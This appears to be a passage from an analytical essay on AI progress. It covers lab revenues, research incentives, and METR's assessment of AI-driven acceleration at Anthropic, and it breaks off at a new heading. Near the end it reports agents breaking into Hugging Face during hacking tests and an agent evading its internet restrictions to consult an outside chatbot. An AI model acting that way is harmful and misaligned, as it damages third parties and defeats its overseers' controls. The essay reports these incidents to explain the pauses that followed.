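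The ARC-AGI-3 scores can't show whether a model that had played a hundred games would learn the next one any faster, because notes in the Standard harness last for only one game.

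## How commercial incentives steer research

A harness that helps a model keep track of a long project can go on sale within months, whereas a safe way to update a deployed model's weights might take years to find or never work. Laboratories may have made more progress on harnesses than on continual learning partly because harnesses bring in money sooner. Revenue speeds up optimisation by paying for compute and rewarding improvements that customers notice, but it may also draw people and chips away from uncertain work.

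### What customers pay for

Anthropic published its accounts for the first time on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives the company's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, the company spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in those six months, more than in the whole of 2025.

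The filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. Most of that is an accounting adjustment, made because notes that convert into Anthropic shares rose in value as the company did. Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million.

OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts, but its audited figures for 2025 leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the totals. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) relays a Bloomberg figure for Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

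| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs that revenue covered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $12.65 billion | 36% | Stock-market filing |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $34 billion | 38% | Leaked audited accounts |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $16.98 billion | 96% | Stock-market filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | – | – | Press report |

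The two companies' revenues may not be directly comparable. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when Anthropic sells through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, it counts the full price as revenue, including the part those companies keep.

In 2025, investors paid for most of both laboratories' work. By the first half of 2026, customers were paying for nearly all of Anthropic's. The company has also promised to buy far more compute. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) puts its commitments at more than $530 billion over eight to ten years, and Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion. Even the lower figure is $53 billion to $66 billion a year, about Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. These commitments give the company a strong reason to work on whatever customers will pay for next.

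Customers respond quickly to changes in quality. About 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from usage-based charges, according to Huxiu, so sales rise as soon as people give a better model more to do. Growth can also slow quickly, as it did in 2026, when revenue rose by 144% between the first and second quarters but by only 45% between the second and third. Mowshowitz partly attributes the slowdown to people disliking several of Anthropic's models and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

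### Why coding comes first

Coding brings in a lot of revenue under per-token billing, because a programming agent can work for hours and use many tokens. Companies are also slow to switch suppliers once they have built an agent into the systems that test and release their software. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) describes this reluctance to switch as better protection for Anthropic than its benchmark scores.

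PitchBook credits Anthropic with 54% of the market for coding models in large companies. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* attributes the same percentage to a November 2025 survey of 495 American decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. PitchBook also puts revenue from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, at $2.5 billion a year. That figure looks out of date or incomplete next to Anthropic's total revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter, and it may leave out customers who use Claude through other companies' programming tools.

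Coding is also easy to grade, and since much of AI research is programming, a model that gets better at coding can help build its successor. A laboratory that trained a model to draft contracts would get a product to sell, but not much help with its own research.

Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In its IPO filing, Anthropic also warns investors that the growing use of AI in its own research may make its models advance faster than its safety work, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

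Customers and researchers want only some of the same things from AI. A bank may want an agent that makes routine changes to old software without breaking it. A researcher would also like an agent that can tell which of ten experiments is worth running, but few customers pay for that.

### The case against waiting for an idea

Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies loved scaling because it was "a very low-risk way of investing your resources", whereas paying for research meant telling people to go away and come up with something. He said scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", and everyone started to do the same thing. He added that a company with products needs engineers and salespeople, and has to devote much of its research effort to product features.

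Sutskever has a stake in this argument, because his company has raised billions of dollars without selling anything. But he also said he might release something earlier than planned, because he thinks people learn what powerful AI is like only by seeing it.

A company could favour tuning even when a search for new ideas is worth more on average. In an invented example, a tuning project costs $100 million and has a 90% chance of bringing in $200 million within a year, so its expected return is $180 million. A search for a new learning method costs the same and has a 2% chance of bringing in $20 billion, so its expected return is $400 million. But the company would have to pay for 35 such searches, or $3.5 billion in total, to have an even chance of at least one success. If three rivals then copied the method and all four shared the proceeds equally, the expected return on each search would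 drop to $100 million, which only covers its cost.

Laboratories seem to copy each other's research often. In *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti (2026) reports that people at the leading laboratories say secrecy doesn't slow research, because staff change employers so quickly that the work might as well be public. Hassabis disagrees. He said commercial pressure makes companies share research less openly than they used to, which he called a shame but understandable. He also said Google now has to balance serving its users against training new models. He gave no figures for either change and described no written publication rule.

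DeepMind worked for years without pressure to contribute to Google's profits. Google then merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to pool the compute needed for the Gemini models, according to Fortune (2026). In The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*, Hassabis describes a faster, more entrepreneurial way of working since the merger. These accounts don't show how much exploratory research the laboratory gave up, if any.

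On a Google DeepMind podcast in late 2025, Hassabis said that the race between companies makes rigorous science harder but has also brought in much more money and sped up progress. He had originally planned to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and use it for projects such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

### Departures, budgets and outside money

Well-known researchers who left mostly cited scientific direction. According to Transformer, LeCun said before leaving Meta that making language models bigger would not by itself produce human-level AI. Silver wrote that he wanted his new company to be "a place where the full ambition of the reinforcement learning paradigm can flourish". Neither complained about commercial pressure in these statements, although Silver's implies that DeepMind was no longer such a place. Some researchers have also moved between large laboratories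 to do exploratory work, as Shazeer did when he joined OpenAI.

Hassabis, who has since become chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said on the same podcast that Google DeepMind puts half its effort into scaling and half into innovation. This is the most direct public estimate of how a large laboratory divides its work, but he didn't say whether he was counting people, chips or money. "Innovation" is also vague, and part of that half could be optimisation, because he told CMSWire that scaling up involves innovation too and mentioned "blue sky ideas" for new network designs separately.

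Profit-seeking investors have also funded uncertain work. SSI, AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Flapping Airplanes have raised billions between them, and Transformer reports that World Labs has raised $1 billion, Odyssey $310 million and Unreasonable Labs $13.5 million. Together the seven companies have raised more than $11 billion, about 8% of the $141.1 billion Anthropic has raised. That is enough to test many ideas, though not all of it necessarily goes to the best ones. AMI Labs chief executive Alexandre LeBrun predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

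Anthropic could also choose to pursue long research projects. It had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, and that a company organised by its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to stop a long project. Competition could still discourage one. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks halves every 6 to 12 months. At that rate, between 1/64 and 1/8 of the lead would remain after three years.

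### What 7.2 million papers show

If everyone really did start doing the same thing, published research should have become less varied. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for this in about 7.2 million English-language computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. From each abstract they took the ten most distinctive keywords, meaning words that stand out in that abstract but are rare elsewhere. They counted how many papers used each keyword in a given year, then measured how uneven the counts were with the Gini coefficient:

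G = 2 · Σ(i · xᵢ) / (n · Σxᵢ) − (n + 1) / n

Here n is the number of keywords and xᵢ is the number of papers that use the i-th keyword, ordered from least to most common. G is 0 if every keyword is equally common and gets close to 1 if a few keywords account for almost all keyword uses.

The coefficient was roughly flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, to 0.33 in 2025. For scale, four keywords that appear in 2, 4, 6 and 8 papers would have a coefficient of 0.25, and moving one paper from the rarest keyword to the most common would raise it to 0.325. Attention narrowed, but most topics still had many researchers.

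AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same period. Lu and colleagues also assigned authors to AI, systems or theory, and found that 53.81% of 918,862 moves between these fields ended in AI. That share makes the shift towards AI seem larger than it is, because up to half of all moves would have ended there even if equal numbers had joined and left. Meanwhile, peer reviewers' average confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale.

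Lu and colleagues tracked ideas over time by treating every noun in the titles and abstracts as an idea. A noun counts as established once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that standard. New nouns became more common after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, then less common. Each time, the number of active nouns followed an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling and later dropped below it. The drop was small after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. AI kept producing more new nouns than other fields, whose rate fell below its pre-2012 level. Lu and colleagues conclude that a breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that researchers would have used to build the next one.

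*Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that counting new nouns is a poor way to measure new ideas. The count would miss reasoning models, for example, because "reasoning" was a common word long before o1. Compute, investment and commercial demand also grew after 2017, and the study can't separate their effects from the Transformer's. It leaves out most unpublished industry work, so if companies now hold back their more original research, published research could become narrower even if research as a whole has not.

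The study doesn't measure how good models are, so it can't show that their progress has slowed. Lu and colleagues are warning about the next breakthrough, and laboratories could keep improving current models for years while the supply of alternatives shrank. They also say the years since 2022 are "too thin for a definitive claim". They accept that converging on a successful method can be efficient, but want institutions to protect enough variety for a successor to emerge.

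### Science as product and training ground

AI companies sell to accountants without practising accountancy, but they do scientific research themselves. In The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, says the company's researchers "genuinely care" about science. Profit is another motive. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, has 17 possible drugs in development.

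The Economist thinks AI laboratories work on science probably mainly because it improves their models. Laboratories are running out of difficult tests, and unsolved mathematical problems are very hard, but a computer can check their proofs. Some people suspect that the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI published this autumn were a by-product of training. If so, the company got publicity, new mathematics and practice for its models from the same work. Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* describes how Google's AlphaEvolve has similarly been used both to improve a 50-year-old method for multiplying matrices and to schedule work in data centres.

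A project can therefore be both ambitious science and optimisation. It would do more for general ability if the skills a model learned carried over to other tasks. The Economist cites preliminary research led by Yong Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in which training a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on questions about protein folding also improved its spatial, scientific and general reasoning. Results from one model don't establish that skills carry over in general, and training on science problems with checkable answers could also make models' abilities more uneven.

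### Whether optimisation is all that is left, or what pays

Laboratories might concentrate on optimisation because nothing else is left to do, or because other work pays later and less reliably. Sales figures don't show which reason is right, since a profitable company would do much the same in either case.

AI laboratories are still looking for new network designs, which they would have little reason to do if they were sure that only optimisation remained. But a rich company might pay for such work as insurance, even if it thought success unlikely. The amount of exploratory work would therefore be more informative than the fact that it exists, especially if laboratories reported it every year in both chips and staff.

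DeepMind's history suggests that commercial pressure affects what researchers choose to work on. While Google protected it from that pressure, the laboratory concentrated on reinforcement learning and games, and OpenAI scaled up Transformers and turned them into ChatGPT. DeepMind then shifted towards language models. It had a commercial reason, but also a scientific one, because ChatGPT had shown how well such models could work.

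A laboratory could run a fairer test by freeing some randomly chosen researchers from product work for several years, with as much compute per person as their colleagues. If their ideas improved later models at least as much as their colleagues' did, the laboratory had probably been neglecting useful research because it took too long to make money. If they found almost nothing, optimisation might be all that was left, or the missing ideas might take longer to find.

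The new companies are a rough version of this experiment, since most have no product to distract them. If one of them succeeded with an idea that a large laboratory had considered but dropped for lack of chips, that would be good evidence of neglect. The case for optimisation would be stronger if they instead trained ordinary language models on graded tasks, as their rivals do.

Businesses would probably pay a great deal for a model that learned their habits as a new employee does, so lack of demand can't explain the slow progress on continual learning. Laboratories may still have invested too little in it, because success is uncertain and rivals could copy the method. But with so much money at stake, the main reason is probably that the problem is hard.

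## How fast the leading laboratories are advancing

Outsiders' tests of released models show that progress sped up in 2024 and that the pace has been fairly steady since. Progress inside Anthropic seems to have sped up again in late 2025. Most of the evidence for that comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator that spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data.

### What public models show

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model, combined from many benchmarks. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, then finds the values that best fit the formula

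expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α measures how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Since models from neighbouring years share some benchmarks, the fit can place GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra on one scale even if they have few tests in common.

Epoch AI's tables give GPT-4 a score of about 126 in March 2023, o1 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by 9 or 10 points a year before o1 and by about 14 a year afterwards. The rate from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 a year, but an error of a point or two in either model's score would explain the difference from 14.

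Epoch AI fitted curves to four measures of progress to look for the cause of the earlier change. Three of the measures (the ECI, a mathematics index, and METR's measure of task length) had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise rate.

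METR's measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR built the first version in 2025. No single benchmark was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the newest models, so METR combined three. The easiest had 66 small steps from software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest had research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR then fitted each model's success rate with a curve of roughly this form:

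P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March, reached at least 16 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The formula helps explain why, because it predicts similar success rates on shorter tasks for models with very different horizons. If β is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete 80% of four-hour tasks and 94% of one-hour tasks, while one with a 32-hour horizon should complete 89% and 97%. With few long tasks in the set, a handful of lucky or unlucky results can double or halve the estimated horizon.

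METR can't simply write longer tasks, because someone has to measure how long each one takes a person, and timing even one attempt at a task of several weeks is expensive. The title of METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the situation: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update covers only public models.

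### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to look at its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its main conclusion is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

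According to thezvi, METR saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, records of how efficiently the company trains them, and figures for training compute in many areas. It also saw staff numbers, surveys, counts of code changes, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about what those agents had done without help. METR interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

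The result depends heavily on the unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October. METR dated each one by the day most Anthropic employees could first use it, which put it on the same timeline as the models released to customers.

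The benchmark evidence comes from an index called AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models.

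| Estimated acceleration | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5, before the newest internal models |
| 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main analysis of AECI scores |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same scores under other assumptions |
| 1.4 | An analysis that includes other laboratories' models |
| About 2 (roughly 1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgement, including evidence it can't publish |

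The overall figure of two is a judgement by people who had seen much more than the index. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project agreed with it. METR had expected otherwise, because improvements get harder to find and depend partly on compute, so a company that wants to go twice as fast usually has to increase something else enormously. METR's change of mind is some evidence that the unpublished material was persuasive, but it is weaker evidence for the figure than the material itself would be.

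The index may also exaggerate the gain, as METR acknowledges, because it consists mainly of tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning improves performance most easily on such tasks. An Anthropic model could improve twice as fast on them while its judgement about which experiment to run improved at the old rate, and AECI would barely reflect the difference. But the index could also miss progress. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR noted scores on mathematics benchmarks hadn't risen much faster even as AI systems began solving famous open problems.

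### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, it would be improving them only 1.2 times as fast without AI. The 80% figure is METR's subjective estimate after weighing the possible causes, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

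METR is most confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute didn't cause the acceleration, though that compute has grown. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part then. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Rodriguez's summary, these causes can't easily explain why the faster pace has lasted. The timing also fits AI as a contributing cause, since the acceleration began at about the point when Claude could write code unaided for hours.

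Interviewees described how AI might have this effect. Each idea used to take a day or two to implement, so people skipped some experiments. One researcher said that AI help had led the team to try far more. Another had seen colleagues find promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This is the kind of gain to expect if most research work is engineering and repeated trials, as Clark describes it.

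AI mostly assisted people in this work. Staff told METR that what AI did entirely on its own was a small part of the acceleration, though there were signs that it would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. The figure is a share of work rather than of progress, so if Claude mostly leads routine jobs, that 26% could produce much less than 26% of the improvement in the next model.

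### Twelve times as productive

In informal Slack polls included in METR's assessment, Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to report how much the most capable internal model increased their productivity. On average, they said it made them about 12 times as productive in October, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. Infobae reports that METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree.

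Earlier surveys had already produced doubtful numbers. An older technical report gave a median speedup of 2x and an average of more than 3x for heavy users. wunan, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, didn't believe these figures because METR had previously found that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work. Anthropic then reported a fourfold productivity gain for Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make Mythos as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without AI, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls this very unlikely.

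METR had criticised one of these surveys in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR said that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed with the report's conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate. It also objected that the report hadn't considered whether AI might substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

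Respondents to METR's own survey in the spring reported that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times. METR (2026) expected speed to rise more than value, since people can now quickly do many things that weren't worth doing before. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR saw reasons to doubt the size of these figures too, though only 3% of respondents gave answers odd enough to discard.

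Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) estimated how much this would raise a researcher's total output. The increase must be less than eightfold because coding is only part of the job, but every economic model he tried gave more than twofold. He assumed that the new code is as good as code written before 2025 and no wordier. That may well be false, since AI models can write a lot of code that a person would have shortened or left out. Kwa's colleagues disagree about the assumptions, and only Claude has checked his mathematics.

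A twelvefold gain per person and a twofold gain for the company could both be right, because faster researchers still need compute for their experiments. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that doubling the overall pace would require researchers to be about ten times as productive. That is close to twelve, but the estimate is very rough and only mildly supports the polls.

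### Other explanations

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the scores show a jump rather than a lasting change in the rate of progress. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. According to Rodriguez's account of his argument, Anthropic's progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before after allowing for that gain. The separate calculation that includes other laboratories' models happens to give the same figure.

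For the public models, Ord's reading is at least as natural as METR's, because the scores show a step at Mythos and little other sign of a change. The internal models make his reading harder to defend, because their scores keep moving further above the old line, and METR thinks they make a lasting change more plausible. But three models are few, and all three finished training within about four months. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied to Ord that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

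Another possibility is that reinforcement learning, a new training method, was growing from a low base. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the difference to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. This is the overhang that McGrew described. If total training compute grows fourfold in a year, as usual, and the share going to reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10%, compute for reinforcement learning grows fortyfold.

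So METR's finding about training compute may not exclude this explanation. METR had figures for the separate areas of training and may have checked, but the public version doesn't give enough detail to show how. The explanation fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. If it is right, gains should fade as the share grows from its low base, whereas on METR's account, gains from AI assistance should continue or increase. Anthropic's internal scores hadn't faded by October 2026, which counts somewhat against the low-base explanation, though 2027 would be a better test.

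Anthropic may also have been catching up. METR acknowledges that the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. It also suggests that Anthropic's models may have been less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Either would explain why the figure drops to 1.4 in a comparison with other companies. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to test this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

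Laboratories cannot raise revenue by practising for a benchmark, but revenue has a similar problem as a measure. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of revenue grew, the combined growth rate rose towards Anthropic's, which would have happened even if neither company had sped up.

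### What Anthropic redacted

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that material had been removed and say whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says that readers must therefore rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine the removed evidence into an overall assessment.

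METR can reasonably claim to be independent. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR also kept control of its conclusions. But Anthropic chose what to disclose, first to METR and then to the public, and outsiders can't tell whether a different selection would have led them to a different answer.

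METR's tentative finding of no major bottleneck over the next 12 months is especially hard to judge from outside, because METR's own understanding of the question changed several times as new details arrived. Outsiders can partly check only the compute part. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $70.7 billion of payments due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so these payments would raise its annual rate of spending by about three quarters. That increase is consistent with METR's finding, but it doesn't show how much compute researchers will get for experiments.

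McCandlish defended the redactions in a post on the day the assessment appeared. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much" (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the missing evidence made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would have revealed commercial secrets and shown other laboratories how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He promised that Anthropic would share its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", along with new safety and security measures.

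His argument about risk is sound if the secret is a technique that others could copy. It is weaker for a number, such as how much AI assistance had improved algorithmic efficiency, because competitors would learn little from it about how to achieve the same improvement.

### Anthropic's own threshold

How close the figure is to two matters in practice for Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve, includes a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". According to Cotra's summary, the company meets this threshold if overall capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

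Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its progress, but not yet by a factor of two. It was less definite in the private version, which METR read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

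In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold, and said the public report had understated the acceleration overall.

Anthropic also warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in an amended version of its stock-market filing that The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* dates to 2 November. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic had not judged any current model to have met the threshold. The company also admitted that it hadn't always noticed a significant acceleration straight away, and might miss one again. It did not expect to be able to safely let Claude design its successors without meaningful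 human oversight.

Cotra argued four days later that METR's findings already put Anthropic over the threshold. According to Rodriguez, a later filing stated that the company had crossed it, based on both its current pace and what it expected from its next models, and was still working out the implications. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the measurements, so the change in the official answer between August and November is little evidence that the pace changed much.

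### OpenAI and Google

METR has assessed only Anthropic in this way. OpenAI's main public evidence is its September statement that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still directed the system and set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

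These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they measure what its agents can do rather than how much faster its models are improving, so none of them corresponds to METR's 1.9. The hundredfold rise in the share of research compute that OpenAI used for running coding models likewise shows heavy use, but not what the company gained from it. Still, GPT-6 Astra's ECI score and mathematics results make it hard to believe that OpenAI is far behind.

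Even less is public about Google. It has described particular successes, such as AlphaEvolve's scheduling of work in its data centres, and Hassabis has estimated how the laboratory divides its effort between scaling and innovation. Neither shows whether Google's models are improving faster than they used to. Google could be undergoing an acceleration like Anthropic's with no visible sign except better products, and some of those improvements would have happened without it.

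### Why the public trend can look steady

If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast, the steady rise of the ECI needs an explanation. Part of the explanation is that the index's frontier depends only on whichever company has the best model. A laboratory in second place that speeds up doesn't move the frontier until it takes the lead, and by then people may attribute the change to a single good release.

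Growing delays before release can also hide an acceleration. Suppose a laboratory's internal models improve by 28 points a year, twice the public trend. At the start of the year it releases models two months after they are ready, but by the end it waits eight months, because it needs longer for safety tests or prefers to keep its best model for its own researchers. Over those 12 months, customers see only six months of internal progress, or 14 points, so the public trend doesn't change. If the delay then stopped growing, public scores would begin to rise at 28 points a year.

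Nobody outside the laboratories has enough data to say whether delays have grown by anything like this much, but Anthropic had three unreleased models that were better than anything it had made public when METR examined them. Its next release, on 9 November, was Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model. Observer reports that only vetted organisations can use Mythos, so most people may not get a model's full abilities when it is released.

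Anthropic's researchers can also run far more copies of a model, for far longer, than an ordinary customer would pay for. One commentator quoted by thezvi puts the difference at roughly ten-thousandfold. That figure is a guess, but the effect is real, and a benchmark run on an ordinary customer's budget won't capture it.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately delayed some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models close to release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models, said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several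 weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. This time it said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, and it later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses seem to have lost the laboratories little time. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, and a company can use them for safety work or for experiments that the pause doesn't cover. Anthropic finished training Models 3 and 4 between August and October, so its pause evidently didn't stop the work. OpenAI had a successor to Astra in use by November. The September pause may have caused a longer delay, since agents that use tools now do much of a laboratory's engineering, but OpenAI hasn't published an estimate.

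On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He added that progress would "still seem fast". The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and President Trump disagreed. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Mowshowitz interprets its stock-market filing to mean that it won't slow down beyond that unless the rest of the industry does too.

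## What each view implies for future speed

Unless laboratories choose to slow down, their speed will depend on what limits them. If only optimisation remains, AI agents can take over more of the work, and progress should accelerate as the agents improve. If a basic idea is missing, scores on graded tasks may keep rising quickly while broader abilities depend on a discovery whose timing nobody can predict. If experiments are the main limit, progress should roughly follow growth in computing power, however good the agents become.

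Forecasts of acceleration depend on two opposing effects. Better software makes AI researchers more productive, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

### The feedback loop

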